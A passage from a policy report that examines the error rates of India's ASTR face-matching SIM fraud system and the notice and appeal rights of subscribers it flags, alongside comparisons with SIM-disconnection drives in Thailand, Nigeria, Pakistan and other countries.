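Acting only on groups of ten or more matching photos would remove almost all flags caused by coincidence. At a false match rate of one in a billion, 58% of lines in the first run would match at least one stranger, but only about 340 lines would match nine or more, assuming matches are independent. The true number would be higher because some faces are common and relatives resemble each other. The 500 connections with one photo in Punjab would still be flagged, but someone with two or three fraudulent SIMs would not be caught.

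People who compare the photos miss some false matches. In an experiment that Grother describes, reviewers looked at lists of eight candidates chosen by software. When the right person was absent, they correctly rejected the whole list 72% of the time. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing strangers, but thinks people may do better with twins and siblings if the photos are good.

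### What ASTR's own totals imply

The department has never explained which of these details it uses, but the size of its list is a clue. If every false match in the first national run had led to a flag, an ASTR false match rate above about five in a trillion would have produced more than the 4.087 million flags the department reported.

That would be a very low rate. In NIST's border-photo test, the threshold implied a false match rate of about one in 16 million for East European women, the group used to set the threshold. A search of 878.5 million photos at that rate would give each person about 55 false matches. Something in ASTR must therefore remove nearly all the false matches an ordinary search would produce.

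There are several possible explanations, and they differ in what they mean for subscribers:

- The 97.5% threshold may be so strict that it catches little except copies of the same picture. ASTR would then make few mistakes, but it would mainly catch sellers who reuse a photo and miss a fraudster who poses for a new one each time.
- C-DOT may ignore small groups, or compare faces only within a state or among one seller's customers.
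- Officials may have set the threshold to produce a list that operators could handle. NIST notes that users sometimes set thresholds this way, to limit the work sent to human reviewers. The number of flags would then reflect the operators' capacity as much as the amount of fraud.

The total also limits the number of wrongly flagged lines to 4.087 million. The actual number could be far lower, depending on the false match rate. If that rate was one in a trillion and every false match led to a flag, about 770,000 flags, or 19%, were wrong, even if all the others were fraud. At three in a trillion, the share would be 57%. At one in a hundred trillion, it would be about 0.2%, and the department's claim of high precision would be fair.

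Telling these rates apart takes a very large test. If the false match rate were one in a trillion, C-DOT would need to compare about five trillion pairs of different people to expect five false matches. That is every possible pairing of 3.2 million photos. It would also need nearly perfect records, because one person listed under two names would look like a false match. Checking a random sample of the flags by hand would take much less work and would measure precision directly.

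### The April 2024 figures

By 30 April 2024, operators had cut 8,272 of the 10,834 numbers in one small batch flagged by the government. The other 2,562 (24%) could be read as the flagged subscribers who turned out to be genuine.

These flags probably came from public complaints rather than from ASTR. *DoT starts blocking mobile handsets and disconnecting mobile numbers involved in frauds*, a trade-press report, lists the 10,834 among the results since the launch of Chakshu, the public reporting service, two months earlier. PSU Watch gave the figures directly after a report that AI analysis had picked out 680,000 lines with suspect identity documents, which could suggest that the same analysis produced both. Numbers that people report as fraudulent should have a far higher base rate of fraud than the whole subscriber list, so the precision of these flags, even if it were known, could not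 be applied to ASTR.

The 24% doesn't measure how many people passed re-verification, because some of the 2,562 lines may still have been waiting for a check when the count stopped on 30 April. Chakshu had existed for about 60 days by then, as long as subscribers in the later batch of 680,000 were given to re-verify.

The biggest difficulty is that an honest subscriber can also fail. Let *p* be the precision of the flags, *a* the share of fraudulent holders who fail re-verification and *b* the share of genuine holders who fail. Then

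share of flagged lines cut = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The government has published only the left-hand side, which is 76% here. Suppose that no case was pending and every fraudulent holder failed. The precision would be 76% if every genuine holder passed, 53% if half of them failed, and about 5% if three-quarters failed. In the 53% case, 2,562 of the 8,272 lines cut would be genuine. If a fifth of the fraudulent holders instead passed with convincing forgeries, and every genuine holder passed, the precision would be about 95%.

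The same equation applies to ASTR, where 95% of flagged lines had been cut. Assuming all fraudulent holders failed, the precision was about 90% if half the genuine holders failed and about 51% if nine in ten did. No published figure rules out a rate of nine in ten, though it sounds extreme.

Official descriptions blur the distinction between flagged and fraudulent lines. In its entry on the ITU site, C-DOT calls all 8.1 million flagged lines fraudulent, including the roughly 400,000 that operators had not cut. The Department of Telecommunications counts 6.7 million "fraudulent connections", of which operators cut 5.9 million "after verification". Any of the other 800,000 or so that passed verification were not fraudulent, and the status of any not yet verified was unknown.

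## What notice and appeal does a disconnected subscriber in India get?

A genuine subscriber whom ASTR flags can usually keep the line by proving their identity. The number of wrongful cutoffs therefore depends heavily on whether subscribers receive the notice and can comply with it.

India has two procedures for disconnecting a suspect phone line. In re-verification, the operator checks the subscriber's identity. Under Rule 5 of the Telecom Cyber Security Rules, the government decides whether someone has misused the number. The 8.8 million disconnections in the official total came through re-verification, as Prokerala reported. The government has not published how many lines it has disconnected under Rule 5, or which procedure led to the 5.09 million disconnections prompted by reports from the public.

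### The re-verification timetable

The Department of Telecommunications set the timetable in instructions to operators dated 7 December 2021, which Communications Today's *DoT undertaking Proof of Concept of DIU* reproduces almost in full. The department wrote that a flagged line would keep working during re-verification "in order to avoid inconvenience to the genuine users flagged inadvertently", so it expected false positives. But the operator withdraws service in stages, so the line works fully only for a while.

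| Stage | Ordinary case | Ordinary case, subscriber roaming abroad, disabled or in hospital | Line identified by police, a bank or spam complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls and data stop | within 30 days | within 60 days | within 5 days |
| Incoming service stops | within 45 days | within 75 days | within 10 days |
| Operator disconnects the number | within 60 days | within 90 days | within 15 days |

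The ordinary timetable covers people over the nine-line limit, lines that someone has reported on the public portal as not theirs, and lines whose holder the operator suspects. The list of cases does not include ASTR's main target, the same face registered under several names. The department gave the holders of 680,000 such lines 60 days in 2024, so it seems to use the ordinary timetable for them too.

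People on the fast timetable get no extra time for illness or travel. A patient who spends two weeks in hospital after a bank's fraud team reports their number can come home to find it disconnected. The instructions also let police and banks choose whether the operator re-verifies a line they report or disconnects it without re-verification. Other lines associated with the reported one go through re-verification.

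These periods are all maximums, and the instructions set no minimum, so an operator that stopped outgoing calls on day 10 would still have acted "within 30 days". The days run from the first message the operator or the department sends, whether or not the subscriber reads it. Money9's *Holding more than 9 SIM cards?* (2021) mistakenly reported that the 60 days ran from 7 December, which would have given every subscriber the same deadline.

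The one real advantage of the staged withdrawal is that it works as a second notice. Subscribers who ignored the texts will notice when outgoing calls fail, and on the ordinary timetable they still have about 30 days to act. Incoming calls and login codes work for the first 15 days. But subscribers can no longer phone the operator from that line or open its app on mobile data.

### What the subscriber has to prove

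To pass, the subscriber submits a photograph and an identity document, which an employee of the operator compares with the stored record. The subscriber can use any document on the approved list, even if it differs from the one used to buy the SIM. The shop cannot see the stored details, so a dishonest seller cannot use them to coach a customer.

This test works well for a subscriber whom ASTR has confused with a lookalike. A schoolteacher mistaken for a mechanic only has to match her own file, and she will. She does not have to explain the mechanic's line, and the department never has to show her the match. The operator must tell her why it is restricting service, but it could satisfy this requirement by saying that her re-verification is overdue.

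Other honest people may fail the test too. A man who bought a SIM in good faith from a seller who reuses one customer's photo may have a stranger's face in his file, and he will fail even though he is the real user of the line. Someone whose file has a misspelled name, a surname from before marriage or a blurred scan of a 15-year-old photo may also fail.

The operator must immediately disconnect a subscriber who fails re-verification, but one who never responds can keep incoming calls for up to 45 days. The instructions don't provide for a second attempt. They name the department's regional offices as the authority for "all issues" that arise, so a subscriber who fails would have to persuade one of them.

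A flagged subscriber cannot move to another operator until the check is complete. For people over the limit, the department flags every line they hold, including the nine they are allowed. They can surrender lines or transfer them to a blood relative or legal heir. Disconnections begin, newest line first, only if a later search still finds more than nine lines.

### Does the notice reach the right person?

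Operators must send reminders "regularly" by text, automated call, email, app "or any other available methods". They choose the channel, and the cheapest is a text to the flagged line.

A migrant worker who carries the phone will get the text, but it looks much like a scam, and a careful person may well delete it. Fraudsters threaten people with disconnection to extract personal details, and in March 2024 the department warned the public about callers who impersonate it and make this threat.

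Migrants within India get no extra time, since the extension covers only international roaming. In an earlier drive to re-verify every subscriber with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, the Department of Telecommunications (2017) told operators to re-verify people living outside their home region wherever they were. It also created alternatives for people who could not give biometrics, including an automated phone call with a one-time code. The 2021 instructions allow "any of the digital methods available", which may work just as well for migrants who have a smartphone, but they do not require operators to serve those who don't have one.

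Travellers abroad are covered only if their Indian SIM is roaming. A student who takes out her Indian SIM and uses a local one is not roaming and receives no texts. If she uses the Indian number only for her bank's login codes, she may not discover the problem until a payment fails months later.

A woman using a SIM registered to her husband gets the text, but only he can pass the check. If the operator sends the notice by email or app instead, it may go to him, and she may hear nothing until her calls stop.

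These cases matter because a genuine holder who shows up with documents should nearly always pass. If many of the lines disconnected after ASTR flagged them belonged to genuine holders, most of those holders probably never got the notice, did not trust it or could not act on it in time.

### What changed in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, the government issued the Telecommunications (User Identification) Rules, a new legal basis for subscriber checks. According to *Telecommunications User Identification Rules 2026 Explained*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Corpseed, subscribers must now give biometrics when they buy a line, replace a SIM, change their name or ask for disconnection, and when the government orders re-verification. People with an Aadhaar number normally use it. Others submit documents and a live photograph, and operators must offer an alternative to anyone who cannot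 have their face captured. The government gave operators three months to prepare and may extend this by up to three more.

Rule 7 reverses the order of the 2021 procedure, so the subscriber loses service before proving their identity. If the government learns that an operator provided a line in violation of the identification rules, it may order immediate suspension, then fresh biometric identification by a deadline it sets, and then disconnection if the subscriber misses the deadline.

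It is unclear how often this will replace the slower procedure. One face under several names could easily count as evidence of a violation, but the 2021 timetable is still in use. Although the department issued instructions under the same title again in February 2022, according to its list of circulars, its circular of 17 August 2026 still refers operators to the December 2021 letter for people already over the limit. Its web page *Circulars/Notifications/Presentations/Others* also files that letter under the 2026 rules. Corpseed's *Section 3(7) of the Telecommunications Act 2023 is now in force* calls the result a "layered framework".

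The Department of Telecommunications still sets the deadlines in instructions, which it can change without amending the rules. Its *Instructions to be specified on the portal* (2026) says that operators re-verify users according to instructions issued "from time to time".

New lines get much harsher treatment. The August circular's limit check relies on terms in the application form and suspends an excess line at once. The operator must tell the customer that they already hold the maximum, but the customer has no 30-day period to contest it.

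Several other changes affect people who use a line registered to somebody else:

- A transfer to a relative now requires a no-objection certificate and biometrics from both people. If the registered holder has died, the relative needs a death certificate instead. A wife whose husband has left her and refuses to cooperate has no obvious route.
- A company must report a change in who uses one of its SIMs within three working days, and the new user must give biometrics within seven. Otherwise the operator suspends the line, so an employee can lose service because the employer forgot.
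- An operator that discovers forged documents or impersonation must ask the police to open a case. The man with a stranger's photo in his file therefore has reason to fear turning up at all.

The rules also include a safeguard against impostors who ask for a subscriber's line to be disconnected. The government can require operators to text users about any request made on their lines. If the user replies that they made no such request, the operator must suspend the change and, where necessary, restore a line it has already disconnected. Corpseed's account includes no equivalent safeguard for a line that the government wrongly ordered the operator to cut.

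### The dropped biometric database

The draft rules of September 2025 would also have created a Biometric Identity Verification System, a database of subscribers' biometrics shared across the industry. Law students objected in NLIU Bhopal's *Comments on the Draft Telecommunications (User Identification) Rules, 2025* (2025) that it was unclear who would run or audit the system. The final rules leave it out, according to Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026).

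This was a real retreat, but it did not stop the sharing of face photos. Hindustan Times reported the change on 22 August, a day before the department was due to start giving operators photos of people who had reached the limit on phone lines. ASTR still searches the photos that operators collect. These arrangements rest on circulars and operators' licence terms, so the students' question about audit applies to them too.

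### Suspension under Rule 5

Rule 5 does not ask who the subscriber is. It asks whether the use of a number has endangered "telecom cyber security", which the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules, 2024* (2024) define broadly enough to include fraud, impersonation, sending a fraudulent message and "any other means which may have security risk". The rules took effect on 21 November 2024. The ordinary sequence is:

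1. The government examines a report, identifies the number and its registered holder, and sends the holder a notice with details.
2. The holder has seven days from receiving the notice to answer in writing. Without an answer, the government goes straight to an order.
3. If the holder answers, the government must give them a reasonable opportunity to be heard.
4. The government issues an order with written reasons. It may suspend the number for a stated period or disconnect it permanently.
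5. The holder has 30 days from the date of the order to object in writing.
6. The government hears the objection and upholds, changes or revokes its order.

Unlike re-verification, this procedure gives the subscriber details of the allegation, written reasons and a hearing. Its weakness is that the government makes the accusation, decides the case and hears the appeal. The rule does not require a different official to hear the objection, and it does not name an appeal to anyone outside the government.

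The rule also sets no standard of proof. The notice goes to the holder of a number whose use is "alleged" to have caused a danger, and after an order the holder must give reasons why the action should not stand. This can be hard for an innocent subscriber. If a fraudster abroad disguised a call so that it displayed a Delhi shopkeeper's number, the shopkeeper would need to prove he did not make the call, but the best evidence is in the operator's records. Such cases should be rarer now, since PIB's *Digital Intelligence Platform Driving Decisive Action Against Telecom Frauds* (2026), a government press release, reported a reduction of nearly 99% in disguised calls.

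The seven days run from receipt of the notice, so a notice that never arrives should not start them. The 30 days run from the date on the order, even if the copy takes three weeks to reach the family home of a subscriber working in another state. The rule doesn't provide for late objections.

#### Suspension without notice

The government can skip the notice and hearing where it considers immediate action "necessary or expedient in the public interest". It must record its reasons and can only suspend the number, not disconnect it. "Expedient" is a low standard that almost any suspected scam number would meet.

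There is a good argument for such a power, because a scammer can empty several accounts within the seven days allowed for a reply, and a notice would lead him to switch SIMs. A short suspension followed by a prompt hearing would address this risk while limiting the harm to an innocent subscriber. Rule 5 provides for a hearing but sets no maximum length for an emergency suspension and no deadline for deciding an objection, so a "temporary" suspension can last as long as the government takes to review it.

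Objecting carries a risk too. When the government reviews an emergency suspension, it may turn it into a permanent disconnection.

#### What can follow from one order

The government may extend an order against one number to the holder's other lines and to devices linked to them. It may keep a list of the people affected and tell operators to refuse or limit their service for up to three years. It may also give the numbers to banks, apps and other businesses and order them to stop using those numbers to identify customers or deliver services.

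These powers make sense against a gang leader with 50 SIMs, but they are alarming when applied to a father who registered five lines for his family. If his teenage son or a phone thief used one of the lines in a scam, the government could suspend the mother's and grandparents' lines without notifying them separately. The re-verification instructions are more lenient in this case, since lines associated with a reported number get a chance to pass the check.

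Operators must wait a year before reassigning a number suspended or disconnected under Rule 5, and the government can extend this to three years in specific cases. The wait keeps the subscriber's bank codes from going to a stranger and keeps the number available to restore if the objection succeeds. But a review that lasts more than a year could end after the number has been reassigned. The protection also applies only to Rule 5 cases, so a number lost through failed re-verification falls under the ordinary rules for reissuing numbers.

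The rules barely cover restoring a line. The government may revoke an order, but Rule 5 doesn't require it to remove the person from its list or notify banks that acted on the list, so a payment app could still block a subscriber's number after the line is restored.

### The October 2025 amendment

On 22 October 2025, the government extended these powers by amendment to cover any business that identifies customers by phone number. It republished the amendment by mistake a week later and withdrew the second version, so the original remains in force, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening the telecom space in India*.

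Under the 2024 text, the government could already tell such businesses to stop using a number after issuing an order against that number. Now an emergency order can bind both operators and these businesses without notice, as the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) explains. One order can therefore cut off a subscriber's calls and access to a bank account at the same time.

When the government restricts a phone number's use by apps and banks, nobody has to tell the customer, though the customer may be able to object. The 2024 text lets any "person affected by the order" object within 30 days, and the telecom department's FAQ, *Telecom Cyber Security*, still lists that right. Mondaq's *DoT notifies amended rules for telecom cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, reads the amended rule as giving consumers neither notice nor recourse, which may be a little too pessimistic if the right to object survived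 the amendment. Even if it did, a customer who isn't told about the order will probably blame the app when it stops accepting their number.

Jugiani reports in a paper for CUTS that consumer groups, businesses and policy researchers sent detailed comments on the draft. The government changed little in the final version and gave no reasons for rejecting their suggestions. Jugiani recommends clear safeguards before suspension and a pilot before national rollout.

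### Where a subscriber can complain

Most people will start with their operator, which must run a complaint centre and an internal appeal. The telecom regulator, TRAI, strengthened both on 2 November 2026. Complaint centres must now run round the clock instead of 16 hours a day, and customers can file complaints and appeals through the operator's app, according to IANS's *TRAI revamps telecom complaint redressal system with enhanced customer support, stricter oversight* (2026). Software may handle some of this work, but human staff must be available 16 hours a day, and operators face penalties of up to 2 million rupees for mishandling cases, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026).

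The Hindi daily Amar Ujala reported in *ट्राई ने बदले शिकायत निवारण के नियम* (2026) that TRAI cut the deadline for filing an appeal from 30 days to 15. If the limit does apply to filing, disconnected subscribers have less time to appeal after losing the phone service they would have used to do so.

These improvements help someone whose operator made the mistake, for example by losing their documents. They help much less when the operator acted on a government flag, because the operator can't overrule the department. Under the 2026 identification rules, complaints about biometric checks go to the operator, while under the August circular, disputes about the line limit go to the department's regional offices. A customer who disputes a face match in a limit check could reasonably be sent to either. People can also complain about the department through CPGRAMS, the central government's general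 grievance website.

Outside these channels, three kinds of court or tribunal are relevant:

- **Consumer commissions** hear complaints about poor service, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that this includes telecom companies. They are the cheapest option. An operator will probably defend itself by showing that it followed the department's instructions.
- **The telecom tribunal, TDSAT,** hears disputes between an operator and a group of consumers, but the law leaves an individual's ordinary complaint to the consumer commissions. A consumer organisation might be able to bring a case there for many disconnected subscribers.
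- **High Courts** can review government decisions directly under Article 226 of the Constitution, including an order under Rule 5. The rule's silence about outside appeals does not remove this power.

A High Court petition is the strongest remedy but the least likely to be used. It requires a lawyer, and a first consultation costs far more than a new SIM. Subscribers have the most reason to sue if they lost something a new SIM can't replace, such as access to an account or a number their customers knew.

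### The claim of zero complaints

In an undated trade-press report, *More than 2500 fraud connections being discontinued daily through Sanchar Saathi portal*, the department said the portal had drawn no complaints or grievances, and credited its built-in checks and balances. The department was then still working on a separate portal where people could report lines disconnected by mistake. The report must predate 17 January 2025, because it describes the Sanchar Saathi app as forthcoming and Lokmat Times gives that as the app's launch date.

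It would be surprising if the claim of zero complaints meant that nobody had lost a line wrongly. At 2,500 disconnections a day, operators would cut about 900,000 lines in a year. If one in 10,000 were a mistake, about 90 people would be affected, and if one in ten of them complained, there would be nine complaints. Zero is far easier to explain if those people had nowhere to complain about the portal. They would have gone to an operator's shop or call centre, and complaints made there would not count as complaints "against the portal".

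The department was right to plan a dedicated channel, but a brief search found no announcement that it has opened and no figures for lines restored after a mistake. India also has no published overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed.

Some of the missing numbers should already exist. The 2021 instructions require every operator to send the department's regional office a monthly report of successful and failed re-verifications, transfers, surrenders and disconnections. The department could add these up and publish how many flagged subscribers proved they were genuine. The instructions do not list appeals or restorations among the items to report.

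## What happened where other governments cut off unverified SIM cards?

ASTR flags a line because its photo resembles another, before the subscriber has done or failed to do anything. Other governments have used a simpler method, ordering everyone in a region or country to register again by a set date and having operators cut off those who don't. Any biometric check in these systems compares the subscriber with one stored record instead of hundreds of millions, so people rarely lose a line because they look like someone else.

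Under these schemes, people lose service because they did not register or could not. Some thought the text message was a scam or lived too far from a shop. Others were labourers whose fingertips were too worn for the scanner to read, or people to whom the state had never issued the identity number it now required. The schemes in effect treat being unregistered as a sign of crime, but it is a poor one because most people who miss a deadline are honest. Criminals also have more reason than villagers to get a line registered, if necessary with someone else's papers.

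### Thailand's deep south

Thailand began in the provinces of Yala, Pattani and Narathiwat and part of neighbouring Songkhla. Most people there are Malay Muslims in a mainly Buddhist country, and a separatist insurgency has killed about 7,000 people. Insurgents set off some of their bombs by mobile phone, and a deputy army spokesman argued that registration would let investigators trace the bomber, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thailand orders phone users in Muslim-majority south to submit photos* (2019).

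An earlier rule had required SIM buyers in the area to give fingerprints and a photo. Existing subscribers had 120 days to do the same or lose service, according to the trade site ID Tech Wire. Officials were supposed to have 30 fingerprint scanners ready for the launch, but The Nation's *Glitches hit new SIM-card registration system in deep South* reported several problems on the first day.

The government announced the face-registration rule in April and June 2019 and set a deadline of 31 October, Thai PBS World reported. The rule also covered visitors. Subscribers took their identity card to a shop, where staff photographed the card and the person's face. Some customers needed up to 20 attempts before the software accepted a picture, according to Prachatai English. In the rest of Thailand, an identity document was enough.

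The deadline later moved to 30 April 2020, and from 12 May people began complaining that their phones had stopped working. The Cross Cultural Foundation, a Thai human rights group, collected the complaints and published a joint statement with other local groups, *If 'No One Left Behind' applies* (2020). According to army figures in the statement, 7,305 officers had helped to complete 888,813 face registrations by early December 2019, out of 1.5 million numbers in the area. About 611,000 numbers, or 41%, were still unregistered less than five months before 30 April.

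The government has never published the number of lines cut. The journalist Rina Chandran reports in *In Thailand's Muslim south, phones cut off in surveillance crackdown* that the foundation's director, Pornpen Khongkachonkiet, estimated that about a third of nearly a million registered SIMs had been disconnected or were at risk. That would be about 330,000 lines. The estimate is only a rough guide to the scale because it combines lines already cut with lines that might be. It also starts from a smaller total than the army's 1.5 million, perhaps because some of those numbers were no longer in use.

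Even so, it shows that the flag was a poor way to identify insurgents. If insurgents held 5,000 of those 330,000 SIMs, which is probably an overestimate, about 98% of the lines on the list would have belonged to other people.

Most of the people affected were poor, old or rural. Of the 1.5 million numbers, 1.2 million were prepaid, and the foundation says prepaid users mostly come from low-income households. Chandran reports that many of those cut off were elderly people or villagers who could not get to a town in time. Because the pandemic had closed schools and restricted movement between villages, the disconnections kept children from online lessons and left families unable to call for help.

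Chandran describes a teacher in Yala who had bought his mother a phone so that they could talk almost every day. Her line went dead because he did not give his biometrics for its SIM, and he had to ask his sister to check on her. As with the Indian families who share one man's registration, one person lost service because another missed the deadline.

Others refused on principle. A 21-year-old in Songkhla told Coda Story that he would not give his face and fingerprints because he did not trust the government with them. Security forces were already collecting DNA from Malay Muslims and installing thousands of AI-enabled cameras in the same provinces, according to New Mandala's *The Patani Panopticon*. An army spokesman told BenarNews, in *Thai Officials Order Cellphone Owners in Deep South to Have Photos Taken*, that people were free to give up their phones but could not then say that their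 rights had been violated. The rule treats a subscriber who objects to a police database the same as an insurgent, since both are unregistered.

Subscribers got better notice than in many such drives. They received regular texts from late 2019, and a sample text offered a code for checking a SIM's status and a recorded explanation in the local Malay language. The warnings ran for about six months, but operators still cut off many people. More reminders would not have helped people who could not travel or who objected to the photograph.

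The groups behind the joint statement demanded immediate reconnection. They argued that customers had not agreed to biometric registration when they signed up, and that applying the rule to only one region discriminated against its Muslim majority. The foundation also sued the regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), on behalf of a Pattani resident. The case was pending in late 2021, and no ruling has been widely reported since.

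A police commander told Chandran that attacks triggered by mobile phone had fallen since the order, but gave no figures. The fall may be real, but it would be hard to credit to the SIM rule because the main insurgent group had declared a pandemic ceasefire in April 2020, weeks before the cutoffs began. Bombers can also switch to radios or timers, so phone-triggered bombings could fall without a fall in total bombings.

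### Thailand's nationwide deadline

In August 2025 Thailand's telecom regulator, the NBTC, ordered operators nationwide to correct their subscriber records within a year to combat online crime. As the deadline approached, it asked the public to update their details by 30 August 2026, Jaruphan (2026) reported in the Thai newspaper Daily News.

The NBTC said that only people who had received a text from their operator needed to act. But when AIS, one of the largest operators, introduced a code for checking a line's status, some people who had received no text found that they were unverified, according to *กสทช.สร้างความสับสนยืนยันตัวตน* (2026) in Post Today, a Thai business news site. They included long-standing customers and people who had moved from another operator. Any of them who followed the official advice and waited for a text could have lost their line. AIS serves 47.1 million mobile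 numbers, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), so an error affecting 1% of them would have put 471,000 lines at risk.

By 31 August some SIMs had already stopped working. A source at one operator told Post Today that customers were struggling with the app, crowding into service centres and waiting a long time for the call centre. Post Today pointed out that few people pay attention to texts when scams are so common, and warned that the cutoffs could affect mobile banking.

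Operators had asked for more time, but only the NBTC's board could grant it, and an internal dispute had kept the board from meeting. Without a decision to postpone it, the deadline took effect automatically. A week later, 148 items were awaiting the board and Thailand's consumer council was pressing it to convene, according to Post Today's *สภาผู้บริโภคถกร่วม 3 กสทช. เร่งเปิดประชุม 6 คน กำหนดอนาคตทีวี* (2026). A safer rule would have let the cutoff lapse unless the board voted to go ahead.

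The operators seem to have softened the deadline in practice. On 2 November True Corporation, which runs the True and dtac networks, announced a campaign lasting until 28 February 2027. Customers can dial a free code to check their status, and those with complete records don't need to do anything. A month later True was still warning that incomplete lines "may" be suspended, so it had evidently not cut them all off in August. Press reports don't give the total number of lines cut off.

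True is also offering smartphones as prizes to customers who update their details. The prizes probably persuade some people who ignored the earlier warnings. But a scammer would also promise people a free phone for confirming their identity, so the campaign may make real scams easier to believe.

Annual checks would give customers more chances to miss one. In October 2023 the NBTC consulted on a draft that would make anyone with six or more numbers verify their identity every year. According to the NBTC's summary of the hearing, True's representative supported verification but warned that repeating it yearly would burden honest customers, who might have to verify several times if they added a SIM later. If 2% of honest customers missed each annual check, nearly 10% would miss at least one in five years.

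### Nigeria's identity numbers

In December 2020 Nigeria's government ordered every SIM to be linked to a National Identification Number (NIN), which a person gets by enrolling with a photo and fingerprints. It first allowed about two weeks, during the pandemic, and then extended the deadline repeatedly. On 4 April 2022 operators barred outgoing calls on unlinked lines. The state had issued about 78 million NINs by then, so most of the country's more than 200 million people did not have one.

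The number of lines barred is usually given as about 73 million, which seems to be the roughly 198 million active lines minus the 125 million or so whose holders had submitted a NIN. The operators' own counts were lower. MTN reported about 19 million restricted customers and Airtel nearly 14 million, and the two companies ran about two-thirds of the country's lines. If the other operators barred lines at the same rate, the total would be about 50 million, still one of the largest bulk disconnections anywhere.

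The restriction was milder than a full cutoff. People could still receive calls and their banks' login codes, and they discovered the problem the first time they tried to call someone. Linking a NIN lifted the restriction. People who already had a NIN could do this quickly, but others had to queue at an enrolment centre, and poor and rural people were the least likely to have enrolled.

The full cutoffs came in 2024. Operators had to block lines with no NIN by 28 February, and later those whose NIN had failed verification. The second group included people who had submitted a NIN and thought they were finished, but whose name or birth date did not match the identity database. When operators blocked large numbers of lines in late July, angry customers crowded MTN's shops, and the company closed them for a day. The regulator then told operators to reactivate the lines for a limited period. It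 set a new deadline in September and reported that 96% of lines had been linked to a NIN.

So a regulator that wants to restore service in bulk can do so with little technical difficulty. Crowds at the shops got service restored within days, which thousands of individual complaints probably would not have done.

Nigerian operators have strong reasons to disconnect too many lines. In 2015 the regulator fined MTN 1.04 trillion naira, then about $5.2 billion, for failing to disconnect 5.1 million improperly registered SIMs, though it later reduced the fine. That comes to about 200,000 naira per line. An operator that faces such a fine, and pays little or nothing for disconnecting an honest customer, will disconnect any line it has doubts about.

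The government argued that linked SIMs would help police find kidnappers, who phone families to demand ransom. Kidnapping did not decline in the years that followed. SBM Intelligence, a Lagos consultancy, counted 3,620 people abducted in the year to June 2023 and 7,568 in the year to June 2024, when enforcement was at its strictest. Kidnappers can use a victim's phone or a SIM that a dealer registered to somebody else, which would lead police to the wrong person. Still, kidnapping might have grown faster without the rule.

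### Pakistan's tax penalty

Pakistan used disconnection to punish people for not filing tax returns. In April 2024 its tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, published a list of 506,671 people who had not filed and ordered all their SIMs blocked by 15 May. The income tax law allows this, and also allows the authorities to cut off electricity and gas.

The law lets the tax authority disconnect a person only after it has sent them a notice to file and the deadline in the notice has passed. The authority can restore the line if the person files or if it accepts that they never had to. But the notice may not reach someone whose address on file is wrong, and a person who owed no return must prove it after their line has been cut off.

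The telecom regulator initially resisted the order, arguing that the order did not bind it and that only about 27% of women had a SIM in their own name. The rest, along with children, used lines registered to men in the family. Blocking one man for not filing a tax return could therefore cut off his wife and daughters, who might have no taxable income. Even if the tax authority identified every non-filer correctly, it may still have cut off many innocent people.

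Operators eventually agreed to block the lines in batches, starting with about 5,000 a day. In mid-May the Islamabad High Court temporarily barred the government from acting against an operator that had not complied, but it lifted the order some weeks later. Press reports that summer put the number of blocked SIMs at roughly 200,000, far fewer than if everyone on the original list had been cut off, with tens of thousands restored after the holders filed.

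The restorations suggest that the threat worked on some people, which is the best argument for it. But fines and bank levies also put pressure on non-filers, and they more directly affect the person who owes the return. The policy was never meant to reduce crime, so there is no effect on crime to measure. Once a state can disconnect phones from a list, any agency with its own list may want to do the same.

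In Pakistan, buyers of new SIMs must pass a fingerprint check, which older people and labourers often fail because their prints are worn. ProPakistani's *PTA Plans Facial Verification for SIM Issuance in Pakistan* (2026) reports that between January 2025 and July 2026, operators issued 70,871 SIMs, almost 4,000 a month, to people whose prints had failed but who had a letter from the identity authority or a medical certificate. The number who failed must be higher, because this count leaves out people who gave up or borrowed a relative's SIM. The regulator now wants to offer a face check as an alternative and has completed trials.

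### Checking new buyers or checking everyone

Indonesia has required face verification for new SIM registrations since 1 July 2026 (CNN Indonesia, 2026, *Mulai 1 Juli 2026, Registrasi Kartu SIM Baru Wajib Verifikasi Wajah*). South Africa may go further. Its regulator's October draft would check new subscribers, and existing ones within two years, against the home affairs department's biometric records and cap each person at five numbers (McLeod, 2026, *Icasa wants your fingerprint before you can get a Sim card*). Papua New Guinea plans to link SIMs to its digital identity system over 12 months (Macdonald, 2026, *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*).

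Suppose a country has 100 million lines and sells 20 million new ones a year, and that 5% of honest people fail the check. If operators re-check everyone, 5 million honest subscribers lose their lines. If they check only buyers, they turn away 1 million honest buyers a year.

The totals are equal after five years, so the main advantage of checking buyers is that they have less to lose and are less likely to fail. A buyer who is turned away has no bank account or customers attached to the new number yet. Many people who fail a re-check never knew about it, but a buyer is in the shop and doesn't need a notice. The clerk also sees immediately that the scan has failed and can try another method. The 5% failure rate should therefore be considerably lower for buyers.

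This advantage disappears when someone replaces a lost SIM, because years of accounts are tied to the old number. An operator that treats the replacement as a new purchase can lock out an existing customer as completely as if they had missed a deadline.

Checking only buyers has a serious drawback, though, because it leaves lines already registered with false papers in service. If a quarter of a country's lines close each year, 42% of the old ones will still be active after three years and 24% after five. Fraudulent lines may last longer, since fraudsters will keep them or sell them at a premium. A government that won't wait can re-check only suspicious lines, as India does with ASTR, but it must then deal with false positives.

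South Africa's draft depends on accurate government records. The home affairs department had blocked about two million identity numbers as suspected duplicates or frauds before a Pretoria court ruled in January 2024 that blocking them without a fair procedure was unconstitutional. If a SIM check uses the same records, a mistake in them could also cause a person to lose phone service. The draft's two-year period gives people much longer to fix such mistakes than India's 60 or 90 days, but the extra time helps only if they learn of the mistakes before the deadline.

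### Does registration reduce crime?

There is little evidence that mandatory SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reviewed the policy in 2016 and found no empirical evidence that it directly does so. The GSMA has an interest in this finding because its members pay for registration and lose customers to it, but governments have had many years to publish evidence to the contrary. Mexico introduced a register in 2009 and repealed it about three years later, after an assessment concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

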